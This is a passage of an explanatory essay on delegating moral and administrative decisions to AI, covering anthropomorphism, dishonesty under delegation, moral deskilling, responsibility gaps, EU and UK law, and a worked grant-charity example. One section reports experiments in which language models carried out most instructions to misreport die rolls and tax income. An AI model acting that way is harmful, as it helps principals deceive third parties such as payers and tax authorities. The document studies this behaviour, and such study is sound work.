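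Fluent language makes the impression of a mind harder to resist. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds, and warns that people may do this even when they know they are talking to a computer. People may also trust a machine's morals without thinking that it has a will of its own. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot about a dilemma. Those who saw the chatbot as more independent also saw it as more moral, but so did those who found it likeable or intelligent.

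Seeing a mind in an AI system could affect who gets the blame for a wrong. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports an experiment with about a hundred people, in which participants who were led to see more of a mind in an AI system held it more responsible and the company less so. The differences were small, and they were statistically significant only because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Neither would have been significant under the more usual two-tailed tests. The result is a reason for the housing office to avoid giving its ranking system a first name and a friendly face, since avoiding them costs nothing, but it is not strong evidence that companies can escape blame by making their systems seem to have minds.

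### What people do when a machine acts for them

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. They could use ChatGPT to carry out the transfer, though this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did.

People with generous dispositions were more likely than selfish people to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that doing so made it easier for them to keep the money. People who thought ChatGPT bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. In a control condition, Tontrup and Sprigman replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary computer program, to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible agent from that of distance alone. They conclude that people use AI to offload responsibility. The stranger gets less money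 whether or not ChatGPT can bear any responsibility.

The way people give a machine its instructions may matter even more. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten rolls of a die and paid them a cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents. Some people made the reports themselves, and others had a simple program do it:

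| How people made their reports | Share who chose complete honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A person who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the program and avoid thinking about it. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same results.

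The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. But the pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reports instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest, so careless clicking is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for a human or for a language model. In the die task, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans, and in a task about declaring income for tax, only slightly more often. But human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing, while the models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity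 did little to reduce cheating by most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of each instruction, reduced it most.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so a buyer shouldn't expect the same percentages today. But the experiment reveals a gap in the housing office's tests, which used only proper instructions. A human assistant may refuse, or at least ask why, if the director asks them to move a councillor's nephew up the list. The office should also give the system improper instructions to see whether it would do the same.

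People may hand over a moral choice even when they have nothing to gain. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, offered people a choice between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin supplements for seven. They could also delegate the choice without learning the outcome. In the first study, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 7% when it was another participant. In a much larger study of Germans and Americans, 28% and 18% did so. Making the donation real instead of hypothetical increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a human.

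Most people in every group made the choice themselves. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people convince themselves that AI is morally capable so that they can delegate to it. People rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate a real choice to it than when the choice was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). People were assigned to the two versions at random, so their earlier beliefs can't explain the difference. But the difference is small, and among people in the first study who chose the AI, 44% said it would decide better, while only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility.

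Other experiments suggest the opposite. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports first results from Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis, in which delegating to AI made people more generous in a game like Tontrup and Sprigman's, but less cooperative in three other games. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation with delegation in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated a partner who had handed a decision to a language model just as well as one whose decision had been given to the model at random.

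So delegation doesn't generally make people selfish. The best-supported finding is probably that vague instructions make dishonesty easier, since the effect was large and appeared in two experiments. Managers often prefer vague instructions. If the director tells a system to "clear the backlog", it might reject every incomplete form, and the director could truthfully say that nobody had asked for that. The director would find it harder to write down and sign the rule "reject families who leave a page blank".

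### Whether people lose moral skills

If a system spots the letters from frightened people for ten years, caseworkers may lose the ability to spot them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor called this loss moral deskilling. *Deskilling dilemma*, an article about medicine, describes it as a decline in ethical sensitivity and judgement caused by relying too much on technology. Doctors affected by it might not notice when a system's recommendation conflicts with what a patient values. Semler's worry that people's moral lives will shrink partly depends on the same prediction.

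Moral deskilling is still mostly a prediction. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature on it. A fall in honesty during an experiment isn't evidence of deskilling, because someone who turns the dial to profit may still know that lying is wrong.

The closest measurement concerns a technical skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill after using AI. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the rate at which they found growths that can turn into cancer fell from 28.4% in the three months before they began using it to 22.4% in the three months after. The true fall could plausibly be from about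 2 to 10 percentage points. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since the study wasn't randomised.

Spotting a growth and spotting a hint of violence both depend on trained attention, so the comparison is plausible. It suggests a risk in having the model highlight worrying passages while the caseworker still does the ranking, an arrangement that otherwise seems safe. The caseworker might become less able to notice what needs judging.

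Other papers predict different effects. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Vallor to suggest that people relieved of technical work might develop their judgement and character instead, though it warns that one narrow skill may always be lost first. In the mathematical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), moral AI changes which human preferences are advantageous, and so which become common in later generations, without making anyone's character worse. Neither paper includes observations of people losing or gaining a moral skill.

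The housing office could test this by giving the highlighting tool to a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers and leaving the other half to read letters unaided. Every few months, both groups would read the same new letters without the tool. If the first group began to miss more of the hints, the office could set aside one day a week for unaided reading, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

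### How responsibility goes missing

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it or could have predicted what it would do. Suppose the ranking system keeps learning from caseworkers' corrections and, after a year, starts ranking families who enclose photographs lower. Nobody programmed this or could reasonably have foreseen it. If a family spends the winter in a car as a result, it seems unfair to blame either the programmers or the office. The same cases can produce Danaher's retribution gap.

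Many such gaps look smaller if, as Johnson argues, people are responsible for the risk they impose even when they can't foresee the particular harm. An office that never retested its system after launch imposed such a risk. A real gap remains only if everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

Sometimes the wrong person takes most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb blame and so protect a company and its technology. When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, wasn't watching the road. But the car's software had also failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. Vasquez had done something wrong, but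 she was also the last, weak safeguard in a system that other people had designed. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

People can also hide behind the technology, as Camilla would if she signed the dismissal letter without reading the files. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. They give the example of the Houston school district, which used scores from a company's software when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The formula was secret and neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores, so a teacher who asked why hers was low couldn't get a proper answer. Yet there was no responsibility gap, because the district had chosen to rely on scores it couldn't explain.

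Decision-makers may benefit from delegating to machines. Hüholt and Szech cite *Hiding Behind Machines* as finding that people punish a decision-maker less for a bad outcome if a machine carried out the task instead of a person.

### Making sure that somebody answers

The most direct remedy for laundering is to name a person who accepts responsibility before the system starts work. The director could sign a document that sets out the grounds for the ranking and the tests the system has passed, and promise to explain and correct the system's mistakes. This also helps with responsibility gaps, because people can agree to answer for things they couldn't have foreseen. For example, a restaurant owner apologises and pays when a careful cook serves a bad oyster, even though nobody deserves blame.

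The promise means little if the named person can't keep it. If the office names a junior caseworker who can't change the system or switch it off, that caseworker becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The named person should be senior enough to stop the system the day something goes wrong, and should know that doing so won't end their career.

Human review can catch mistakes before they hurt anyone, but only if reviewers have time to think and the power to overrule the system. Spending ten minutes on each of nine hundred applications takes 150 hours, or about four weeks for one caseworker. At thirty seconds each, the job takes one day, but the caseworker can do little more than approve the rankings. Time alone may not be enough. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* describes evidence that nurses, doctors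 and other carers seldom question an algorithm's diagnosis, and a risk that they will dismiss its advice outright when it differs greatly from their own view. The office can check for both problems by planting some bad rankings and some surprising but correct ones, then counting how many of each the reviewers change.

Compensation without fault suits cases where everyone took care. A family that should have had a flat would get money for temporary housing without having to prove negligence. But the family could be paid without learning what went wrong, and if paying a few families costs less than repairing the system, the office may keep paying.

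An appeal to a person gives someone like Fabiana a hearing and can bring out facts that never reached the file. But it only helps families who use it. Those who don't finish their forms are unlikely to write a good appeal, and a family that never learns why it came 400th may not realise there is anything to appeal against. The person who hears the appeal also has to look at the case afresh, because someone who only checks that the system ran properly will confirm almost every ranking.

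The named person and the appeal are the two safeguards most worth insisting on for the housing office, since neither costs much and without them a wronged family has nobody to turn to. Carefully reviewing every file might use up most of the time the system saves, so the office could reserve careful review for families near the cut-off and letters that suggest danger. Compensation can cover some of the harm that the other safeguards miss.

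### What the law requires

European law already demands parts of these remedies. The table gives the main rules as of December 2026, with the United Kingdom for contrast:

| Rule | Date of application | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 | A decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects | A basis in contract, law or explicit consent, with safeguards that normally include human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
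| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed (on postponement, see below) | The system serves a listed purpose, such as deciding on public assistance or dismissals | Oversight by trained people with authority; an explanation for those whom a decision seriously affects |
| EU Product Liability Directive, revised version | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | A defective product, including software, causes injury or certain other damage | Compensation without proof of fault |
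| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 for automated decisions | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Notice, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |

An organisation can't escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a ranking that caseworkers almost always follow might count as the decision, even if they sign the letters.

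Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The Act's preamble includes housing assistance among the relevant public services, so the ranking system would probably count as high-risk, as would a system that helped Camilla choose whom to dismiss. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for such uses. An office should confirm which date applies to it before relying on the later one, and it has reason to arrange proper oversight either way.

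The revised Product Liability Directive comes closest to compensation without fault, but it covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A family that misses out on a flat because of a faulty ranking probably couldn't claim under it unless the mistake also damaged somebody's health. The Commission had proposed a companion law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

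The United Kingdom used to have the same rule on automated decisions as the EU. The EU still prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now generally allows them as long as the organisation provides the safeguards. The UK keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive information, such as details of a person's health. Letters to a housing office often mention illness, so the tighter limits might cover much of a British office's work.

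Whether these rules apply depends on what an organisation uses the system for, how much a person takes part, and what harm may follow, not on whether the system is a moral agent. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and possible adaptiveness, which are close to two of Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an agent. But meeting the definition creates duties for the companies that make and use the system, not for the system. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which might have made them liable for damage. The EU has never created that status, so a family that wants to challenge its place on the list still has to complain about an organisation or a person.

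## A deployment decision worked through with numbers

Suppose a charity receives 1,000 applications a year for emergency grants for things like a new boiler or the deposit on a room. Its trustees are considering letting an AI system decide who gets one. The charity and its figures are fictional, but real funders face similar choices. The Clothworkers' Foundation, which had received 1,430 eligible applications by October 2026, has been testing an AI system on past applications, according to Civil Society's *Grantmaking foundation announces trial usage of AI in assessment process* (2026).

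Three of the trustees disagree about the plan. The treasurer and the chair both think the system isn't a moral agent. The treasurer cares only about how the applicants fare, while the chair holds that a decision about somebody's emergency must be a moral action, which only a moral agent can perform. The secretary accepts that machines can be moral agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List tentatively defends the similar view that AI systems, like companies, might be responsible agents under certain conditions.

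### What the job requires

Applicants qualify if they have a low income and an urgent problem and haven't had a grant in the past year. The one-year rule doesn't apply to people who have fled violence, unless the council has already paid for their move. The charity can afford to help everyone who qualifies, so nobody has to weigh one family's need against another's. Whoever decides has to notice the relevant facts, judge what counts as urgent, follow the exceptions and explain refusals. None of this seems to require sharing the applicant's feelings. The trustees might disagree about whether the system approximates or simulates these capacities, but they can agree on where to test them.

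The exceptions need particular care. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested language models on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, leading models correctly answered all 43 questions about a simpler set of rules, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 wrong under an invented law with nested exceptions. It got those seven wrong again in all ten reruns of each. All the mistakes in that round of tests were refusals of people or claims that qualified. The researchers work for Aethis, a company developing a rival kind of system, so they had a reason to look for such failures. The charity can run the same kind of test on its own rules.

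### Thirty fewer mistakes

To compare harms, the trustees count each extra week an applicant waits for an answer as one unit, and they judge a wrong decision to be about as bad as 10 units. An audit found that staff decide 8% of applications wrongly, which is 80 a year. In tests on old files, the system gets 5% wrong, which would be 50 a year. The system would prevent 30 errors a year, or 300 units of harm. That is 0.3 units per application, about the same benefit as giving every applicant an answer two days sooner.

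If the system also answered a week sooner than staff, its speed would be worth over three times as much as its accuracy. The calculations below assume equal speed, to show what the accuracy alone is worth.

The reduction in errors is also uncertain. If the charity audited 1,000 staff decisions and tested the system on 1,000 other files, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 8 to 52 errors a year. With only 200 of each, there might be no reduction.

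The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose wrongly refusing a grant does 16 units of harm and wrongly paying one does 4. If the staff's 80 errors are split evenly between the two kinds, they do 800 units of harm, an average of 10 each. If all 50 of the system's errors are wrongful refusals, as in Simpson and colleagues' March tests, they also do 800 units of harm. The system would then do as much harm as the staff despite making 30 fewer errors.

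### When live cases differ from the tests

Applications may already be changing. Moss, in *Is AI really the driving force behind overwhelmed trusts and foundations?*, quotes an adviser to charities who says that many funders report two or three times as many applications, and that AI lets applicants write them quickly. In a survey of British foundations, 22% of respondents called AI-written applications a moderate challenge and 7% a significant concern. Greater need and cuts in public funding also increase demand. Any of these changes could bring in applications unlike the old files.

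Suppose a tenth of live applications differ from the tested ones, and the system gets 35% of that tenth wrong. Out of 1,000 applications, it makes 35 errors on the 100 that differ and 45 on the other 900. The total is 80 errors, or 8%, so the gain disappears.

More generally, if *d* is the share of unusual cases and *e* is the system's error rate on them, the gain disappears when *d*(*e* − 0.05) reaches 0.03. This happens if a fifth of cases are unusual and the system gets 20% of them wrong, or if a twentieth are unusual and it gets 65% of them wrong.

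This assumes that the staff's 8% error rate already includes unusual cases. If the 8% was measured on the same sort of files as the system's 5%, and staff get 15% of unusual cases wrong, they would make 87 errors in all and the system would still make slightly fewer. The trustees need to know which files the audit covered.

### Giving the unusual cases to staff

If staff decide the unusual tenth of cases and get 15% wrong, they make 15 errors. The system makes 45 on the rest, so the total falls to 60. However, somebody has to recognise the unusual cases first, and if the charity spots only half of them, the total is 70.

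Staff may also do worse when they know that a machine has passed a case to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients who were short of breath. Where the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians working without it made the right choice 62% of the time, and those who saw its predictions were right 50% of the time. Clinicians who were told only that the AI was deferring to them were right 55% of the time. The gap between 55% and 62% could be chance, but these clinicians also missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% for those working without the AI, and that difference is less likely to be chance. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

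The way cases are selected for human review can also lead to mistakes. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three methods that pass difficult cases to people. When the methods passed on about a tenth of a set of chest X-rays, that tenth included between 38% and 48% of the scans showing a rare condition. The researchers then had 226 people sort pictures of galaxies into two types. Those who received mostly one type made more mistakes on that type, perhaps because they doubted that the same answer could be right so often. Similarly, if nearly every file the charity's staff receive is a real emergency, they may start refusing some because they doubt that all of them qualify. Mixing in some ordinary files might help.

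These effects would have to be large to cancel the benefit. If staff got 20% of the unusual cases wrong instead of 15%, the total would be 65, and it would reach 80 only if they got 35% wrong. So the division of work looks fairly robust, as long as the charity can identify the right cases.

### Putting a price on the missing moral agent

The chair thinks something is lost even when the system decides correctly. Let *L* be the loss, in the same units, each time something other than a moral agent makes a decision, and let *q* be the probability that the system is a moral agent. The expected loss per decision is (1 − *q*)*L*, so under the original test figures delegation is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*L* is below 0.3. If *q* is 0.2, *L* must be below 0.375. If staff decide the unusual tenth of cases, the system saves 200 units over the other 900 decisions, or about 0.22 each, and with the same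 *q*, *L* must be below about 0.28.

*L* stands for what Semler thinks is lost when behaviour replaces moral action: whoever decides can no longer wrong or respect the applicant, and the delegator gives up some moral activity. A trustee could set a value for *L* by asking how many extra wrong decisions in 1,000 would be worth accepting to have a person make all 1,000. Accepting 30 would put *L* at 0.3, and accepting 100 would put it at 1.

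Nobody can check such a figure the way they would check an error rate. Trustees who disagree about how often staff are wrong can investigate more files and count the errors, but they could agree about every file and still disagree about *L*. A survey could show how much applicants mind having a machine decide, but people can lose something without minding or even knowing.

It is also unclear how many decisions *L* applies to. Perhaps only people the system decides about wrongly suffer the loss, since only they would have had a complaint. The loss would then occur 50 times instead of 1,000. With *q* at zero, *L* could be as high as 6 units before it cancelled the saving, twenty times the earlier limit.

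The value of *q* also depends on what the trustees mean by a moral agent. The system might well meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria, which don't require a mind, and *q* would then be close to 1. But an agent without a mind wouldn't give applicants what the chair thinks they are owed, so *q* has to measure the kind of moral agency whose absence causes that loss.

The chair may refuse to give *L* any value. Suppose the charity could prevent the same 30 errors by secretly reading applicants' private messages. Most trustees would say that applicants have a right to privacy, and that helping 30 people doesn't entitle the charity to ignore it. They wouldn't put a number on the lost privacy and subtract it from the benefit. If applicants also have a right to a decision by a moral agent, the same reasoning applies. A very large *L* wouldn't capture this, because a big enough gain in accuracy would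 still justify delegation without anyone's consent.

The treasurer can reply that people who meet the published conditions are entitled to a grant, so the staff's extra mistakes may violate rights too. The chair might answer that applicants have a right only to careful consideration by a person, who can make an honest mistake without wronging anyone. That is plausible when staff are wrong 8% of the time, but few applicants would be satisfied with careful consideration if staff were wrong 40% of the time.

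### What each trustee would choose

The treasurer would delegate under the original figures. If a tenth of cases are unusual, delegating everything would no longer reduce errors, so the treasurer would leave the unusual cases to staff.

The chair would reject both plans. An emergency grant matters too much to the applicant to fall under Semler's exception for low stakes, and the charity can't waive the applicants' rights.

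The secretary's answer depends on the particular system, because even if machines can be moral agents, not every machine is one. If the secretary sets *L* at 1, a *q* of 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.1 and delegation is worthwhile, but a *q* of 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.5 and it isn't. Moral agency also wouldn't make the system better at unusual cases, so the secretary has the same reason as the treasurer to give those to staff.

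They might all accept an arrangement like the one the Clothworkers' Foundation plans. Two staff members used to assess each application, and the AI system is to take over one of the two assessments. Staff decide when the assessments differ, and the system can't reject anyone.

Suppose one member of staff and the system separately assess every application to the fictional charity, and a tenth of the cases are unusual, as before. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree about roughly 143 applications and make the same mistake on 8 or 9. If staff review the disagreements and settle three quarters of them correctly, about 44 errors remain, fewer than the 60 under the divided plan, and a person makes every decision. More errors would remain if the staff member and the system tended to misjudge the same applications.

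The charity would save much less time than it hoped, because staff would still read everything. Staff should also record their own answer before seeing the system's, or some will copy it. Whichever plan the trustees choose, they need to name somebody who will be responsible for the results and can stop the system.

### Comforting people who get no grant

Now suppose the charity wants the system to comfort the 400 applicants it turns down, and that the system is no more likely than staff to write something hurtful. This time the deciding step is whether the role calls for feeling or a relationship.

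A higher *q* reduced the loss in the grant decision, but it doesn't help much with comforting refused applicants. Semler's artificial moral agent would understand why a refusal hurts without feeling anything for the applicant. The relevant probability is that the system has felt experience, and the secretary may think this is much lower than *q*. The secretary could therefore let the system decide on grants and still want a person to do the comforting. The chair would want a person too. The treasurer would let the system do it if a trial showed that applicants felt better, as long as the charity was open about using a machine.

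Ten-minute calls to all 400 applicants would take about 67 hours. The system could instead explain each refusal, suggest other funds and offer a call from a staff member. If a quarter of applicants accepted, the calls would take about 17 hours.

### Booking appointments

The answer changes if the system only books appointments with the charity's debt adviser, because the stakes are low. A wrong booking is usually a loss of about 0.1 units, since the applicant can ring and change it. If staff get 4% of 1,000 bookings wrong and the system gets 2% wrong, using the system prevents 20 errors, a gain of 2 units. That benefit is tiny, but the loss from lacking a moral agent is probably tiny too, because hardly anyone is owed a moral judgement about which day to come. Semler's example of an AI calendar fits this case, so all three trustees can agree to delegate booking to save staff time.

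The description of the job could still be wrong. Suppose five applicants mention while booking that bailiffs are coming the next day. Staff would notice all five, but the system misses two and offers them appointments in three weeks. If each mistake does 10 units of harm, the total is 20, compared with the 2 units the system saves. The charity can probably avoid this by asking everyone whether anything is due to happen before the appointment, and having a member of staff deal with anyone who says yes.

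### Signs that should reopen the decision

The trustees should look again if the system starts to behave differently, even if the supplier hasn't announced a change. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their tests in April 2026, most of the earlier failures had disappeared, although the models had kept the same names. An unannounced change could also make a system worse. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a deployed agent's performance also changed when no release was recorded, so a list of updates can't show that old test results still hold.

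The charity could detect such changes by running the same past files through the system every month, but these files can't show whether the system handles new kinds of application well. For monitoring AI that evaluates medical AI, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) therefore recommends combining fixed cases with expert review of new ones.

A small random sample of new decisions won't reveal much. If the system's error rate rose from 5% to 8%, a sample of 100 would contain about 8 mistakes instead of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking 20 unusual files would be more informative, because the system would get about 7 wrong if its error rate on them were 35%, but only 1 if it were 5%. The trustees should include refusals in both samples, because people who were wrongly refused may never complain.

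A change in the applications is another sign. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that people adapt to a system's outputs and find new uses for it. Applicants might learn which phrases tend to win a grant. A freelance grants assessor interviewed by Civil Society worries that AI assessors could favour applications written with AI, at the expense of small charities that can't pay for AI tools. If the system suddenly passes 200 files to staff, or only 40, instead of 100, the trustees should find out why.

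They should measure the staff again too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) stresses that people's reliability changes with fatigue and bias, so neither the 8% nor the 15% is permanent. The reviewers who check the decisions may also change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, changes in who reviewed the agent hid a real improvement. Having new and old reviewers assess some of the same files would show whether the standard has shifted.

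If the money runs short, someone has to choose among people who all qualify, and the original tests of who qualifies would give the trustees very little evidence of how well a model would do this. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models compare pairs of people who needed homelessness services or emergency care. They checked whether a model's choices were transitive and whether repeated runs produced the same ranking. Llama did best on the first check and Qwen on the second, so a charity needs to run both. Even a model that passes both could be consistently biased.

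Finally, the trustees should reconsider if they have reason to change *q* or *L*. At an *L* of 0.5, raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the expected loss from 0.4 to 0.25, enough to reverse the answer under the original figures. The chair could also have a change of mind about the plan if many applicants began asking for a person to decide, or said they would rather have the machine.
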